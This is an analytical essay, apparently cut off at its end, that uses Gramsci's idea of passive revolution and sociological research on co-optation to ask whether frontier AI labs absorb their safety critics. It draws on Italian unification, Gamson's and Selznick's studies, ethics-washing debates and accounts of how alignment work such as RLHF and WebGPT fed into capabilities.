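# AI safety critics inside frontier labs and Gramsci's idea of passive revolution

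## How Gramsci thought ruling groups absorb their opponents

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Safety critics are people or organisations that publicly say these companies are building AI in a dangerous way and ask them to change course. Many safety critics now work for a frontier lab, or have sat on its board, advised it, or taken its money to test its models and study their risks. They may be making the companies more careful from the inside, or the companies may have taken them in while keeping the same business model of raising capital to train ever stronger models quickly and selling access to them to pay for the next ones.

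The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937) described how a ruling group can survive a challenge by making partners of its opponents and granting their demands a little at a time. He called this "passive revolution", and his main example was the unification of Italy in the nineteenth century. Writers on the AI companies do not use his term, so linking the two cases is an analytical comparison. Gramsci himself pointed out the dangers of this method in *Prison Notebooks*. He wrote that the slaves of antiquity and the labourers of the Middle Ages lived in much the same condition, but only the labourers could find allies.

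### The notebooks and the problem behind them

Gramsci grew up in Sardinia, where his family fell into poverty when he was a child. He became a socialist journalist in Turin, and by 1924 he was general secretary of the Communist Party of Italy. Mussolini's police arrested him in November 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* records that the prosecutor at his trial said the court had to stop this brain from working for twenty years, and that Gramsci was sentenced to slightly more than twenty years. Between 1929 and 1935 he wrote about three thousand pages of notes, with limited access to books and with censors reading what he wrote. He never prepared the notes for publication. They are fragmentary, Gramsci revised his ideas from one to the next, and they contain no clean definition of passive revolution.

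Gramsci wanted to explain why Italy had ended up with Fascism after workers across Western Europe had organised and capitalism had gone through a world war and a deep crisis. Part of his explanation was that modern Western states rule by consent as well as force, and win a great deal of that consent through schools, churches, newspapers and private associations. He used the word hegemony for rule through intellectual and moral leadership that others accept. Russian Marxists had used it mainly for the working class's leadership of its allies. Gramsci applied it to the bourgeoisie as well, and studied the founding of the Italian state to see how its rulers had gained hegemony and why they had so little of it among the poor.

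### The Moderates, the Action Party and the unification of Italy

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Italy was divided among several rulers. Austria held Lombardy and the Veneto in the north, the Pope ruled the centre, a Bourbon king ruled Naples and Sicily, and the House of Savoy ruled Sardinia and Piedmont, the region around Turin. A series of small uprisings failed, and much bigger ones broke out in 1848. Milan drove out the Austrian garrison in five days, Venice declared a republic, and Rome did the same early the next year. By August 1849 Austrian and French troops had defeated them all.

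The Moderates wanted a united Italy under a constitutional monarchy, with gradual reform. Their leader in the 1850s was Camillo di Cavour, the prime minister of Piedmont. The Action Party was republican. Giuseppe Mazzini, who founded it in 1853, believed that the people had to unite Italy themselves, by insurrection, and Giuseppe Garibaldi was its leading soldier. Cavour allied with France in 1858, and Piedmont gained Lombardy from Austria in the war that followed. In 1860 Garibaldi landed in Sicily with a thousand volunteers and overthrew the Bourbon kingdom. His conquests went to the king of Piedmont, Victor Emmanuel II, who became king of Italy in 1861. Italy gained the Veneto in 1866 and Rome in 1870. The republicans had done some of the boldest fighting, but they did not get a republic, and the peasants did not get land.

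Gramsci compared Italian unification with the French Revolution. In France, the radical Jacobins had won rural support for Paris by taking up the question of who should own the land. Italy had no such party. The Action Party made no serious attempt to rouse the peasants, so a modern state replaced the old order without most of the population taking part. Gramsci borrowed the phrase "passive revolution" from Vincenzo Cuoco, a Neapolitan who had used it for the failed Naples revolution of 1799, in which an educated minority backed by French armies imitated French models and most people took no part.

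Some historians think Gramsci misjudged the land question. According to the editors of the English edition of the notebooks, Rosario Romeo argued in the 1950s that the lack of land reform helped Italian industry grow. If Romeo is right, industrialisation depended partly on peasants not getting land, and Italy under the Moderates looks less backward than Gramsci made it out to be. This objection applies more to his judgement of the new state than to his account of how the Moderates beat the Action Party.

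### How the Moderates drew their opponents in

Gramsci distinguishes between dominating and leading. A social group dominates its enemies, by armed force if necessary, and leads allies who accept its direction. He insists that a group has to lead before it holds government and keep leading afterwards. The Moderates led the Action Party in this sense before there was an Italian state, and still did in the 1870s. Victor Emmanuel reportedly said that he had the Action Party in his pocket, which Gramsci found crude but accurate in practice. This was partly because of the king's personal contacts with Garibaldi, but more because the Action Party was not based in any particular class, so whenever it wavered, it ended up serving the Moderates' interests.

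Gramsci thought a party comes to lead its opponents by attracting their intellectuals. He used the word for anyone whose work is to organise and instruct other people, including managers, technicians, officials, teachers and priests as well as scholars. Each social group, he thought, produces its own "organic" intellectuals, who give it direction and speak for it. "Traditional" intellectuals, such as the clergy, are left over from an earlier order and keep their prestige. The Moderates were clearly organic intellectuals, since many of them were also company bosses, rich farmers or estate managers and so belonged to the group they represented. The Action Party had no such base, and the country's other intellectuals were scattered. The Moderates exerted a pull on all of them, and Gramsci says the intellectuals of the rising class eventually subjugate those of other groups.

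Gramsci describes specific things that drew intellectuals to the Moderates. The Catholic philosopher Vincenzo Gioberti, who was on the Moderates' side, offered Italian intellectuals a philosophy that seemed original and national and put them on a level with the rest of Europe. Mazzini offered vague phrases, which many educated Neapolitans had learned to laugh at. The Moderates also backed new teaching methods and the first infant schools, some of which broke the clergy's monopoly on looking after abandoned children. This gave teachers a cause within their own profession. Congresses of scholars brought eminent academics together, and lesser academics followed them. Jobs were another attraction, because educated people had few careers to choose from. After 1849 Piedmont took in exiled intellectuals from all over the peninsula and gave them a preview of what a united state would do for people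 like them. Gramsci also lists vanity and professional solidarity.

Gramsci writes that the Moderates' hegemony grew through individual, "private", "molecular" enterprise, without a party programme worked out in advance. Showing that nobody intended to absorb a group of critics, or that each of them accepted a post for good reasons, is therefore only weak evidence that they were not absorbed. Both could be true of every person who went over to Cavour.

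The going over has a name, transformism. Italians coined the word in the 1880s for the politics of Agostino Depretis, who came to power with the parliamentary Left in 1876 and then picked ministers from both sides of the house, until Left and Right no longer differed in substance. Gramsci made it a name for the absorption of opponents into the ruling group in general, and thought that it described the whole public life of Italy from 1848. He distinguished two periods:

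| Period | Who went over | Gramsci's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 to 1900, "molecular" transformism | Politicians of the democratic opposition, one at a time | Their entry into the conservative and moderate political class |
| From 1900, transformism of whole groups | Bodies of leftists together | Former syndicalists and anarchists who joined the nationalists and backed the conquest of Libya, then entry into the First World War |

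In the 1890s a mass of intellectuals moved in the opposite direction and joined the parties of the Left. Gramsci dismissed them as so-called socialists who were really just democrats, but the episode shows that transformism was not an invariable rule, even in Italy.

Gramsci writes that absorbing the enemy's elites amounts to "decapitation" and often puts the enemy out of action for a very long time. He had in mind active people from allied groups and also from groups that had seemed irreconcilably hostile. A movement that loses its leaders this way can keep most of its members and all of its grievances and still be unable to act, because the people who might have turned those grievances into a programme are working somewhere else. Leading an opponent then becomes a way of dominating it without police.

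The group that absorbs its opponents also changes. Each arrival altered the make-up of the moderate camp, which made further changes easier. The Moderates had started out wanting a federation of Italian states, but by 1859 they were working for a single state, which had been Mazzini's aim all along. The opponents they absorbed therefore got a unified Italy, but they did not get a republic, and the countryside did not get the land reform that might have given the republic a following.

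In his notes on Europe between 1815 and 1870, Gramsci describes how demands that the French had won through the Jacobins and Napoleon were met elsewhere in "small doses", legally and by reform. The old landed classes sank from being the dominant class to being a sort of governing caste, but reform protected their political and economic position and avoided a redistribution of land. It also, and Gramsci says "especially", kept ordinary people from going through a period of political experience like the one the French had in the 1790s, in 1831 and in 1848. A small concession therefore meets part of a demand and also removes the occasion on which the people who made the demand might have learned to act for themselves.

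Gramsci wondered whether Fascism was doing the same in his own day, by bringing more planning into industry while leaving private profit alone. He considered it secondary whether the scheme would work, because it had already created expectation and hope, above all in the lower middle classes, and that was enough to strengthen the existing order.

The Moderates led Italy's politicians and intellectuals but not its peasants. When peasants in the south tried to seize land in the 1860s, the new state treated it as brigandage. Gramsci attributed this to the role of Piedmont, an existing state with an army and a diplomatic service, which did for the Italian propertied classes what they had not managed to do for themselves. He called the result "dictatorship without hegemony". Gianmarco Fifi, in *The Dimensions of Passive Revolution*, thinks the phrase is highly misleading if taken literally, since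 the Moderates plainly did lead the Action Party, before and after unification. But the two claims are about different people, and a ruling group can have the full consent of an opposition's leaders and none from the people those leaders claimed to speak for.

### What Cavour understood and Mazzini did not

Gramsci thought the outcome depended on class and jobs, and also on what each side knew about the other.

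Gramsci borrows two terms from the First World War. A war of manoeuvre is a direct assault on the state, and a war of position is the slow capture of strongpoints in society, as in trench fighting. Mazzini stood for popular initiative and the war of manoeuvre, and Cavour for passive revolution and the war of position. Gramsci suggests that Italy needed both men equally. Cavour understood Mazzini's role, at least up to a point, and through it his own, while Mazzini seems to have understood neither. Mazzini's party stirred people up but had no programme of government, so its agitation ended up serving the Moderates. Gramsci says his badly timed ventures benefited only Piedmont.

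The evidence comes from 1848 and 1849. Mazzini reached Milan after the insurrection had already succeeded and started a newspaper to oppose a merger with Piedmont, but won little popular support for his alternative. In Rome he headed the government. In both cities he could have raised an army from the population but had no intention of doing so, and in Rome he passed over Garibaldi and gave the command to a general of the regular army. The stronger evidence comes from after the defeat, when the Moderates reviewed their methods, dropped the ideas that had failed and put new people in charge. Mazzini's followers mostly criticised him by leaving, and many became the left wing of the Piedmontese party.

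The exception was Carlo Pisacane, an officer who wanted peasant armies and tried to give the Action Party a program of its own. Mazzini acknowledged that Pisacane had a strategy, but nobody built a policy on it, and Pisacane killed himself in 1857 after a failed landing south of Naples. Garibaldi's landing three years later succeeded, but he had attached himself to Piedmont's forces and the English fleet shielded him. Cavour then took over what Garibaldi had won.

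Gramsci thought that if Mazzini had seen all this, the two men's efforts would have balanced out differently and Italy would have become a somewhat more modern and less backward state. For that, the Action Party needed a programme of government based on what the peasants wanted, and a planned resistance to the attraction that the Moderates exerted without planning it. The party was afraid to adopt such a programme partly because the demand for land brought back memories of the Terror of 1793. Mazzini's hopes for religious reform also gave the clergy's allies a way to turn peasants against him.

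Gramsci also thought private insight would not have been enough. Historians of his time kept discovering obscure Italians who had seen everything clearly in advance. He says these discoveries refute themselves, because an insight that has to be dug up a century later never became a shared conviction or moved anyone. He thought understanding counted only when an organisation held it and acted on it.

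Gramsci has already said that the Moderates had landowners, employers and a state with an army behind them, and it is hard to see how greater self-awareness on Mazzini's part could have made up for that. Gramsci partly concedes this. He writes that the most the Action Party could have achieved was perhaps to give unification a more democratic character, and that a realistic Mazzini would not have been Mazzini. He is probably best read as saying that Cavour's understanding decided the terms on which the Action Party was absorbed, while who would govern Italy depended on the Moderates' social and military backing.

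### When the attraction works and when it fails

Gramsci thought a ruling group could attract people "spontaneously", as the Moderates did, only in periods when it was really progressive. Such a group moves the whole of society forward, looks beyond its own needs, and keeps training new people to take over new fields of economic activity. Once it has exhausted this role, the bloc of intellectuals around it starts to crumble. Constraint then replaces attraction and becomes less and less disguised, with police measures and coups as its most extreme forms.

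This restriction is real but hard to apply. Apart from expansion into new fields, Gramsci offers no independent test of whether a group is moving society forward. It would be easy to argue in a circle, inferring that a group is progressive because it attracts intellectuals and then saying it attracts them because it is progressive. The symptom of decline is easier to observe than the cause. A group is losing its influence over its intellectuals when it used to keep them by offering interesting work and now keeps them by threatening them.

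Cuoco had meant the phrase "passive revolution" as a warning, but Moderates who feared a popular revolution turned it into a programme of reforming just enough to prevent one. Gramsci rejected that programme, and he was equally worried that readers would think ruling groups always absorb their opponents, which would make opposition pointless. He described passive revolution as a criterion of interpretation, for use where no other active force is dominant, and wrote that the idea "presupposes, indeed postulates as necessary, a vigorous antithesis". The antithesis, a term he took from Hegel and Marx, is the opposing force. It has to develop its own position fully and commit all its resources to the struggle. Otherwise the other side develops fully and also absorbs part of its opponent.

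Scholars disagree about what that sentence means. Alex Callinicos and Roberto Roccu think it makes a vigorous antithesis, meaning serious pressure on the ruling group from below, a precondition for passive revolution. Fifi argues that Gramsci meant the reverse. On this reading, a vigorous antithesis prevents passive revolution, and Italy had a passive revolution because the Action Party was feeble. The text supports Fifi's reading better. The sentence comes right after a warning against defeatism, and elsewhere in the notebooks Gramsci blames Mazzini for failing to see that each side must seek to be itself totally.

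But Callinicos and Roccu also have a point, since ruling groups don't make even small concessions to people who demand nothing and pose no threat. The text and the history both fit an opposition that is strong enough to win concessions but not independent enough to stay autonomous afterward. Fifi objects that Roccu makes the opposition's weakness both a precondition and a result of passive revolution. It can be both over time, because a movement that starts out somewhat dependent becomes more so as it loses its best people.

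Fifi concludes more broadly that the passivity comes from the subordinate groups' own unexamined beliefs, bureaucratic organisations and narrow sectional aims, and that rulers do not impose it. Gramsci's note on the years after the First World War lends this some support. It describes how great masses of people began to move, but chaotically and without direction, and how the opponents of the old order could not turn the disorder to their advantage. Still, the reading leaves rather little room for Piedmont and its army, which Gramsci thought were of the greatest importance to the idea.

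Gramsci saw the independence of subordinate groups as a matter of degree. His plan for a history of these groups begins with the changes in economic production that create them. The groups then attach themselves to the ruling parties and try to influence their programmes, while the ruling groups found new parties to keep the subordinate groups' assent. Next, the subordinate groups create their own organisations, first to press limited claims and then to assert their autonomy within the old framework. The last stage is complete autonomy. Gramsci wanted historians to find out what moved a group from one stage to the next. He treated joining the ruling parties as a stage to study, not a betrayal, and thought it could help or hurt the group.

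### How far the term can stretch

Scholars disagree about whether "passive revolution" can be applied beyond nineteenth-century Italy. The editors of the English edition of Gramsci's notebooks found two meanings in the text: a revolution without mass participation, and a slow change beneath the surface of society when the rising class cannot advance openly. In *Gramsci's Revolutions*, Peter Thomas (2018) counts at least four in recent scholarship, where the term can mean revolution from above, a general theory of how modern states form, a technique of statecraft close to transformism, or a way of analysing capitalism today.

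Thomas thinks it is a mistake to search for the true meaning among these. He traces the phrase chronologically through the twenty-seven notes in which Gramsci sketched the idea, and the chronology fits poorly with the usual story that Gramsci first used the term for Italy and gradually extended it to the rest of the world. The earliest note to use it, from November 1930, already applies it to other countries that modernised through reforms or national wars. The famous passage on the Moderates is some months older, but its first version spoke only of a "revolution without revolution"; Gramsci added "passive revolution" in the margin later. In early 1932 he used the phrase mostly for history, that spring he tentatively applied it to Fascism, and by 1933 he was using it to ask what political action was still possible. Thomas therefore calls it a heuristic formula that guided Gramsci's research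 in different ways at different times, and denies that it was ever a finished concept. Thomas's earlier *Modernity as "passive revolution"* (2006) still treated it as a concept on which historical research could build.

Thomas adds that Gramsci always worked on passive revolution alongside its opposite, the "revolution in permanence", a slogan that Marx and Engels used in 1850. He traces the slogan to the Paris assemblies of the 1790s, which declared themselves "in permanence" to say that nobody else could dissolve them, though most readers take it to mean a revolution that never pauses. For a workers' movement it meant having an organisation of its own, and only a movement that had one could lead others. If Thomas is right, the opposite of absorption in Gramsci's thinking is organisational independence, much more than militancy, which Mazzini never lacked.

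Callinicos wants to keep the term narrow. According to Fifi, he argues that a passive revolution has to move a society from one mode of production to another, as unification helped to move Italy into capitalism. Fascism and American mass production instead managed the troubles of an existing capitalism, and Callinicos would call them counter-revolutionary projects. Chris Hesketh (2017), in *Passive revolution*, quotes Callinicos as saying that without some such limit, the term becomes "another way of referring to the dynamism and flexibility of capitalism".

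Adam Morton has defended a wider use of the term, describing a "continuum" of passive revolution that includes both the making of capitalist states and their later repair. In *Permanent Passive Revolution?* (2016), a post first published in 2012, Morton agrees that concepts should not be stretched across all of history, and confines the term to capitalism. Morton also takes up Gramsci's worry about fatalism, a fair worry about a theory in which the same thing seems to keep happening. Hesketh goes further and calls passive revolution a universal feature of capitalist development that takes different local forms, so both Fascism and Keynesian economic policy count as examples. Roccu is somewhere in between, accepting that a change within capitalism can qualify, but only if the rulers meet some of the demands from below and deflect the rest.

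Thomas's dating weakens one of Callinicos's points, since Gramsci did not start with a narrow Italian meaning and then stretch it. It doesn't answer the other, that a term covering Cavour, Mussolini, Henry Ford and John Maynard Keynes may explain very little, even if it was that broad from the start.

This dispute affects whether the term can be applied to AI companies. By Callinicos's standard, nothing a company does with its critics could be a passive revolution, because capitalism exists before and after. Even Morton and Hesketh write about states and classes, and a handful of firms is neither. Thomas's reading leaves more room, because a heuristic can be applied to a new case without claiming that it is another Risorgimento, Italy's unification. Roccu's requirement that anyone using the term name the demands and say which of them the ruling group met is also worth keeping. Transformism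 is the easiest part to apply to AI companies, because it concerns people, posts and the organisations people leave behind, and needs no theory of modes of production. However, Gramsci supplied no measure for telling an opponent who has been absorbed from one who has won.

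## How to tell absorption from influence

Suppose a researcher who has called a frontier lab reckless for years takes a job there. Over the next two years the lab publishes more of its test results and delays one product, and the researcher stops giving interviews. A friend could say that the critic won some changes and no longer needed the press. Someone less friendly could say that the lab bought the critic's silence with a salary and a few reports. The facts fit both accounts. Gramsci knew how Italian unification had ended when he wrote about it, but nobody yet knows how AI will turn out.

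To tell whether a company absorbed a critic or was influenced by one, one has to know what the critic was asking for and what the company would have had to give up to agree.

### What the demands would cost

Sales of each model, and the promise of a stronger one, bring a frontier lab the capital to train the next. OpenAI began in 2015 as a research organisation with more than $1 billion in donations (Ben Green, *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, 2021). In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, and in March OpenAI announced $40 billion in new funding at a valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had raised $13 billion, and that its sales had grown from a rate of about $1 billion a year in January to more than $5 billion a year in August.

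Anthropic raised more than twice as much in one round as it would sell in a year, even at the August rate, though figures like these go out of date within months. Investors were paying largely for models that did not exist yet, so a demand that delays the next model threatens the company's funding as well as its sales.

This gives a rough way to order what safety critics ask for, from the cheapest demand to the most expensive:

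| Demand | What it would cost the company |
|---|---|
| Safer products | Little, and sometimes less than nothing, because customers want them |
| Testing and disclosure | Staff time, some delay before a release, occasional bad publicity |
| Binding outside checks | Control over whether and when to release a model |
| A conditional halt | Sales and investment for as long as the halt lasts, if the condition ever arises |
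| Slower development | A certain and continuing loss of ground to rivals, and of the growth investors paid for |
| Not building the systems | The whole business |

The order reflects how much each measure burdens the company, and one that burdens it only slightly can still do a lot of good. For example, a two-week test might catch a dangerous model.

The middle of the table is also less certain than it looks. A company that promises to halt under certain conditions gives up nothing until those conditions arise, and if its own executives decide whether they have arisen, it may never have to give up anything. Such a promise, which some companies include in their safety frameworks, can therefore be a smaller concession than accepting an outside inspector who can block a release next month. A company also loses much less by slowing down if its rivals have to slow down too, so it can sincerely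 support a law whose terms it would never follow alone. It can also support the law without wanting it to pass, if it expects the law to fail.

Companies tend to look for reforms that require little change. Green cites an ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley, which found staff searching for practices "which the organization is not yet doing but is capable of doing". One senior researcher told the ethnographers that people would ignore an ethics process that was a roadblock and added no value, because nothing obliged them to follow it. A LinkedIn engineer defended algorithmic fairness by arguing that a biased product eventually limits the number of users. Such reforms can still be real, but a critic inside a company will find them much easier to get than more demanding ones. A record of small successes is therefore what one would expect from an absorbed critic, but also from a critic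 who never wanted anything more and has achieved their aims.

### Gamson's 53 groups

The sociologist William Gamson tried to measure outcomes like these in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He studied how 53 American groups fared when they challenged more powerful opponents between 1800 and 1945. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, describes the book as basically a critique of pluralism, the view that American politics is open to any interest that organises.

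Gamson scored each group on acceptance and on new advantages. A group gained acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". It gained new advantages if the people it spoke for got something they wanted, during the challenge or in its aftermath. The two scores combine into four outcomes:

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
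| **Accepted** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

The powerful preempt a group when they grant much of what it wanted while excluding it from decisions, and they co-opt it when they include it but grant nothing it wanted.

Co-optation was the rarest outcome, at about 9 percent. Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 also won advantages, compared with 6 of the 28 groups without acceptance. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the assumption that recognition is usually a trap.

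I would not carry the numbers over to AI companies, though.

That step would ignore who the groups were. Gamson's critics complained that trade unions made up a large part of the sample, and a union can still strike after an employer recognises it. A single researcher at a lab can resign, which is a smaller threat. Gamson also scored the acceptance of groups rather than individuals. A lab that hires a critic may still ignore the organisation the critic came from, so many hires would not count as acceptance under his definition.

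A bigger problem for studying passive revolution is that his scoring records whether a group gained advantages but doesn't compare them with everything the group had asked for. Italy's Action Party would probably count as a full response, because its leaders found places in the new political class and it got a united Italy. The score would not show that it got neither a republic nor land reform. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, reports a similar modern case from a study of Western women's movements, which gained access to policy-making and won many new laws. The study describes the result as "failure through success", because the reforms blunted the movement while the causes of inequality stayed in place. Detecting such cases requires scoring each demand separately, since the same critic may have won on testing and been absorbed on slowing AI development.

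It is also hard to know what caused a concession. Suh cites research on whether women's movements increased support for women's issues in Congress between 1956 and 1979. The apparent effect was spurious, and the growing number of women in paid work explained it better. Similarly, a lab might make its products safer because corporate customers insist on it, while the safety critic on its staff gets the credit.

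Other sociologists reanalysed Gamson's data and disagreed about why groups succeeded. Giugni reports that one team found the best predictor of success was whether a group avoided trying to displace its opponent, followed by how many allies it had and whether it was free of factions. Jack Goldstone found that organisation and tactics had no effect, and thought national crises mattered far more. Both results make the influence of AI critics harder to judge. Asking a company not to build its main product is close to trying to displace it, so that demand will probably fail whether or not anyone absorbs the people making it. And if Goldstone is right, critics inside a lab may have had little to do with a concession that follows a serious AI accident.

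### Sharing power and sharing its appearance

Neither of Gamson's scores measures who makes the decisions. Philip Selznick had already studied that question in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a book about the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the authority in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region, and the agency prided itself on working through local people. Selznick used "co-optation" to mean bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability.

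Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation shares only the appearance of power. Local farmers' associations helped to run the authority's fertiliser programme and gave it a public face, but had little say over policy. In informal co-optation, the organisation shares actual power with people strong enough to insist on it. The authority left its farm programme largely to the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. These groups then turned the authority against rival federal farm agencies and against public ownership of land around the reservoirs.

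So in Selznick's sense, critics can be co-opted and still win. Green, who cites both Selznick and Gamson, uses the word more narrowly, for cases where an institution adopts parts of its critics' case, often gaining their support and a better image, without acting meaningfully on their demands or giving them authority to make decisions. Green's sense is more useful for studying AI companies, because Selznick's would also cover critics who had taken over a company's safety policy.

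Green gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Four of its 52 members were ethicists. Metzinger had the job of drafting "red lines" that AI applications should not cross, and industry representatives had them removed. That is formal co-optation, but Metzinger still publicly called the group's guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted, and deliberately vague". In 2020 the human rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by large technology companies. It said that civil society had a shrinking role there and that it had not found any change in the companies' attitudes. A seat without power is therefore a reason to suspect absorption, but the person in it may still leave and say why.

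Selznick's informal co-optation is harder to observe, because an organisation that has quietly given power to one outside interest has good reason not to advertise it. A lab's published list of advisers could therefore overstate the influence of the people on it and leave out someone who has more influence.

Absorption can take years to become visible. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005) follows community mediation in the United States, which arose in the late 1970s as an alternative to slow and expensive courts. Its advocates also wanted local control over how people settled disputes. Over the next quarter of a century the movement became increasingly institutionalised, and its relationship with the courts led to varying degrees of co-optation. A study of its first few years could easily have missed this. Some AI critics have been inside the companies for only a year or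 two, so any verdict on them has to be provisional.

### The "ethics bashing" objection

Green applies the concept of co-optation to the codes, ethics boards and sponsored research that technology companies adopted in the late 2010s. He thinks these gave companies a diluted version of criticism that had begun with activists, journalists and scholars, and helped them avoid regulation, which is usually called ethics-washing. Drawing on research into other movements, he says a movement is especially vulnerable to co-optation if some of its factions will work with companies and if its cause lends itself to technical fixes that distract from structural change. AI safety fits both descriptions fairly well, though the critics Green has in mind worry mainly about discrimination, surveillance and corporate power.

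Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) go further in *Economies of Virtue*, writing that former critics are now paid to teach AI ethics courses, and so train a new generation of professionals who serve the companies' interests. They also describe the field as financially dependent on the organisations it tries to hold to account.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti coined the term "ethics bashing" for the opposite mistake. Bietti complained that people disgusted by corporate ethics boards had started to dismiss moral reasoning about technology along with them. A more general objection is that any outcome can be interpreted as absorption. If a critic takes a job, the company has bought them, and if they refuse, it has marginalised them. Any concession is a small gesture to keep people calm, while the lack of one shows that the critic was only ever decoration. If every outcome counts as confirmation,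 the theory gives no reason to believe that absorption happened in any particular case.

Being paid to criticise can't be enough to make someone absorbed, as Phan and colleagues' own case shows. Their book grew out of a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from an academy supported mainly by public money, and they admit that AI ethics was an attractive subject partly because it was easy to fund. Few readers would conclude from this that the editors had been absorbed.

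A dispute that Green recounts went wrong in a related way. In 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, wrote that "ethical AI" served a corporate effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Some readers answered that this ignored the many people in the field who exposed and resisted harm. Others, including the scholars Lilly Irani and Ruha Benjamin, endorsed the article and said that such critical work was not "AI ethics" at all. They may have been right about how they saw their own work. But if the field is defined to exclude independent work, everything left in it is compromised by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. Ochigame's own claim that the Partnership on AI's recommendations consistently matched what the companies wanted was better, because a reader could check it against the recommendations.

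Insiders can say that they win arguments in private and would lose their influence if they talked about it, which is also impossible to disprove. Selznick's findings are consistent with this claim but don't make it likely in a given case. An insider who relies on it should eventually be able to point to something the company did that it would not otherwise have done.

It also helps to judge the outcome separately from the critic's character, because a sincere person can be absorbed, as Gramsci's account of "molecular" recruitment implies, and a careerist can win a real concession. *The Inner Struggle* (2025) argues that moral concepts and judgements of responsibility are built into how activists experience co-optation, which is probably why the discussion so often turns to who sold out.

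### What would count against absorption

The best evidence against absorption is a lasting concession in which the company gives up something valuable. It should come from the lower half of the table of demands, and the company should have had no other good reason to make it. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after its employees raised ethical concerns. The withdrawal looked expensive at the time because the project could have led to billions of dollars in defence contracts. Green notes that several years later the company was aggressively pursuing Pentagon work again. The employees had influence in 2018, but much less of its effect remained by 2021.

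Public dissent without penalty is also evidence, though weaker. The dissent has to concern something that matters to the business, such as whether to release a model, and customers, investors or legislators have to be able to hear it. The critic should then keep the same job, funding and access to information. Even then, a company may tolerate a few outspoken employees because they make it look open-minded. Silence is harder to interpret, since people keep quiet both when they agree and when they have seen a colleague punished for speaking out.

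Another sign is how a critic's demands change after joining a lab. Absorption should make them shrink. For example, someone who once wanted an outside body with the power to block releases might start asking for better documentation. It counts against absorption if a critic joins to work on testing and later asks for a binding halt. The comparison has to use what the person said before joining, because people tend to remember their earlier views as closer to their present ones than they were.

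A critic who joins a lab might demand less because its models and data show that a danger is smaller than it looked from outside, so shrinking demands don't prove absorption. One check is whether the critic can give reasons that persuade people who don't work there. Another is whether independent critics who see the same evidence change their views in the same direction. If only employees change their minds, it becomes more plausible that their employment explains the change.

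These signs may not occur together. A critic might speak freely and ask for more each year but get nothing, and so be neither absorbed nor very influential. Carlo Pisacane was in roughly this position in the Action Party.

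## Hiring critics one at a time

Jobs, respected colleagues and a cause within their own profession helped draw educated Italians over to the Moderates one at a time. Frontier labs can offer a safety researcher all three, and some things no other employer has.

### What the labs offer

Much of the evidence on why people join frontier labs comes from Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a history of safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and from the long argument that followed it on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write. Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021.

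The labs have the strongest models and the computing power to experiment on them. Someone who wants to study how an AI system deceives its overseers needs a system that can do it. Sam Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, says safety researchers also need practice on the models companies sell, or they will miss simple improvements.

Money and status can also draw critics into the labs. One researcher who has stayed out told Ngo that a job making models more capable would probably pay ten times their present income. Another commenter had needed a grant and an official title to get anything significant done, and described the appeal of a job you can explain to new acquaintances and to your mother. Ngo says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

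Many also believe that their work matters most inside the labs. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains his move from a large funder of AI safety work to a job helping to write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He thought this might be the best available way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also looked forward to working near people who shared his concerns and to seeing firsthand the companies he had written about.

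The number of safety researchers at the labs is uncertain. Someone at Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, estimated in a forum thread that the labs employ more than half of the field, weighted by talent. The estimate came without a list of names or a method, and the weighting depends on the estimator's own judgement of talent. The share also depends on who counts as a safety researcher, since someone who joins a lab because of the risks and then spends three years training larger models might or might not count. The estimate is therefore an impression, from someone who thinks the concentration is harmful. But Carlsmith also calls it a real concern that Anthropic is taking too much of the field's talent, and says he is "biting the bullet" by adding to that concentration.

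### What the safety teams built

Ngo argues that the people hired to make AI safe did a great deal to make it powerful. Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to do what people intend, while capabilities researchers try to make those systems able to do more. He says the distinction between the two kinds of research lost most of its meaning over about ten years.

Around 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were discussing several proposals for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. In one of them, debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. The researchers mostly built a simpler first step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The researchers began with toy tasks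 and moved on to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that was much better at following instructions. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable models would have done very little of this work differently.

Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now running Anthropic, pushed to scale up the GPT models, arguing in part that safety research needed stronger ones. Ngo understands that Paul Christiano, the most influential alignment researcher at OpenAI, opposed this internally, and that his colleague Geoffrey Irving supported it.

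By 2021 another OpenAI researcher, John Schulman, was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project. The rough argument was that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. ChatGPT later reused much of WebGPT's code, as far as Ngo knows. A researcher close to the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

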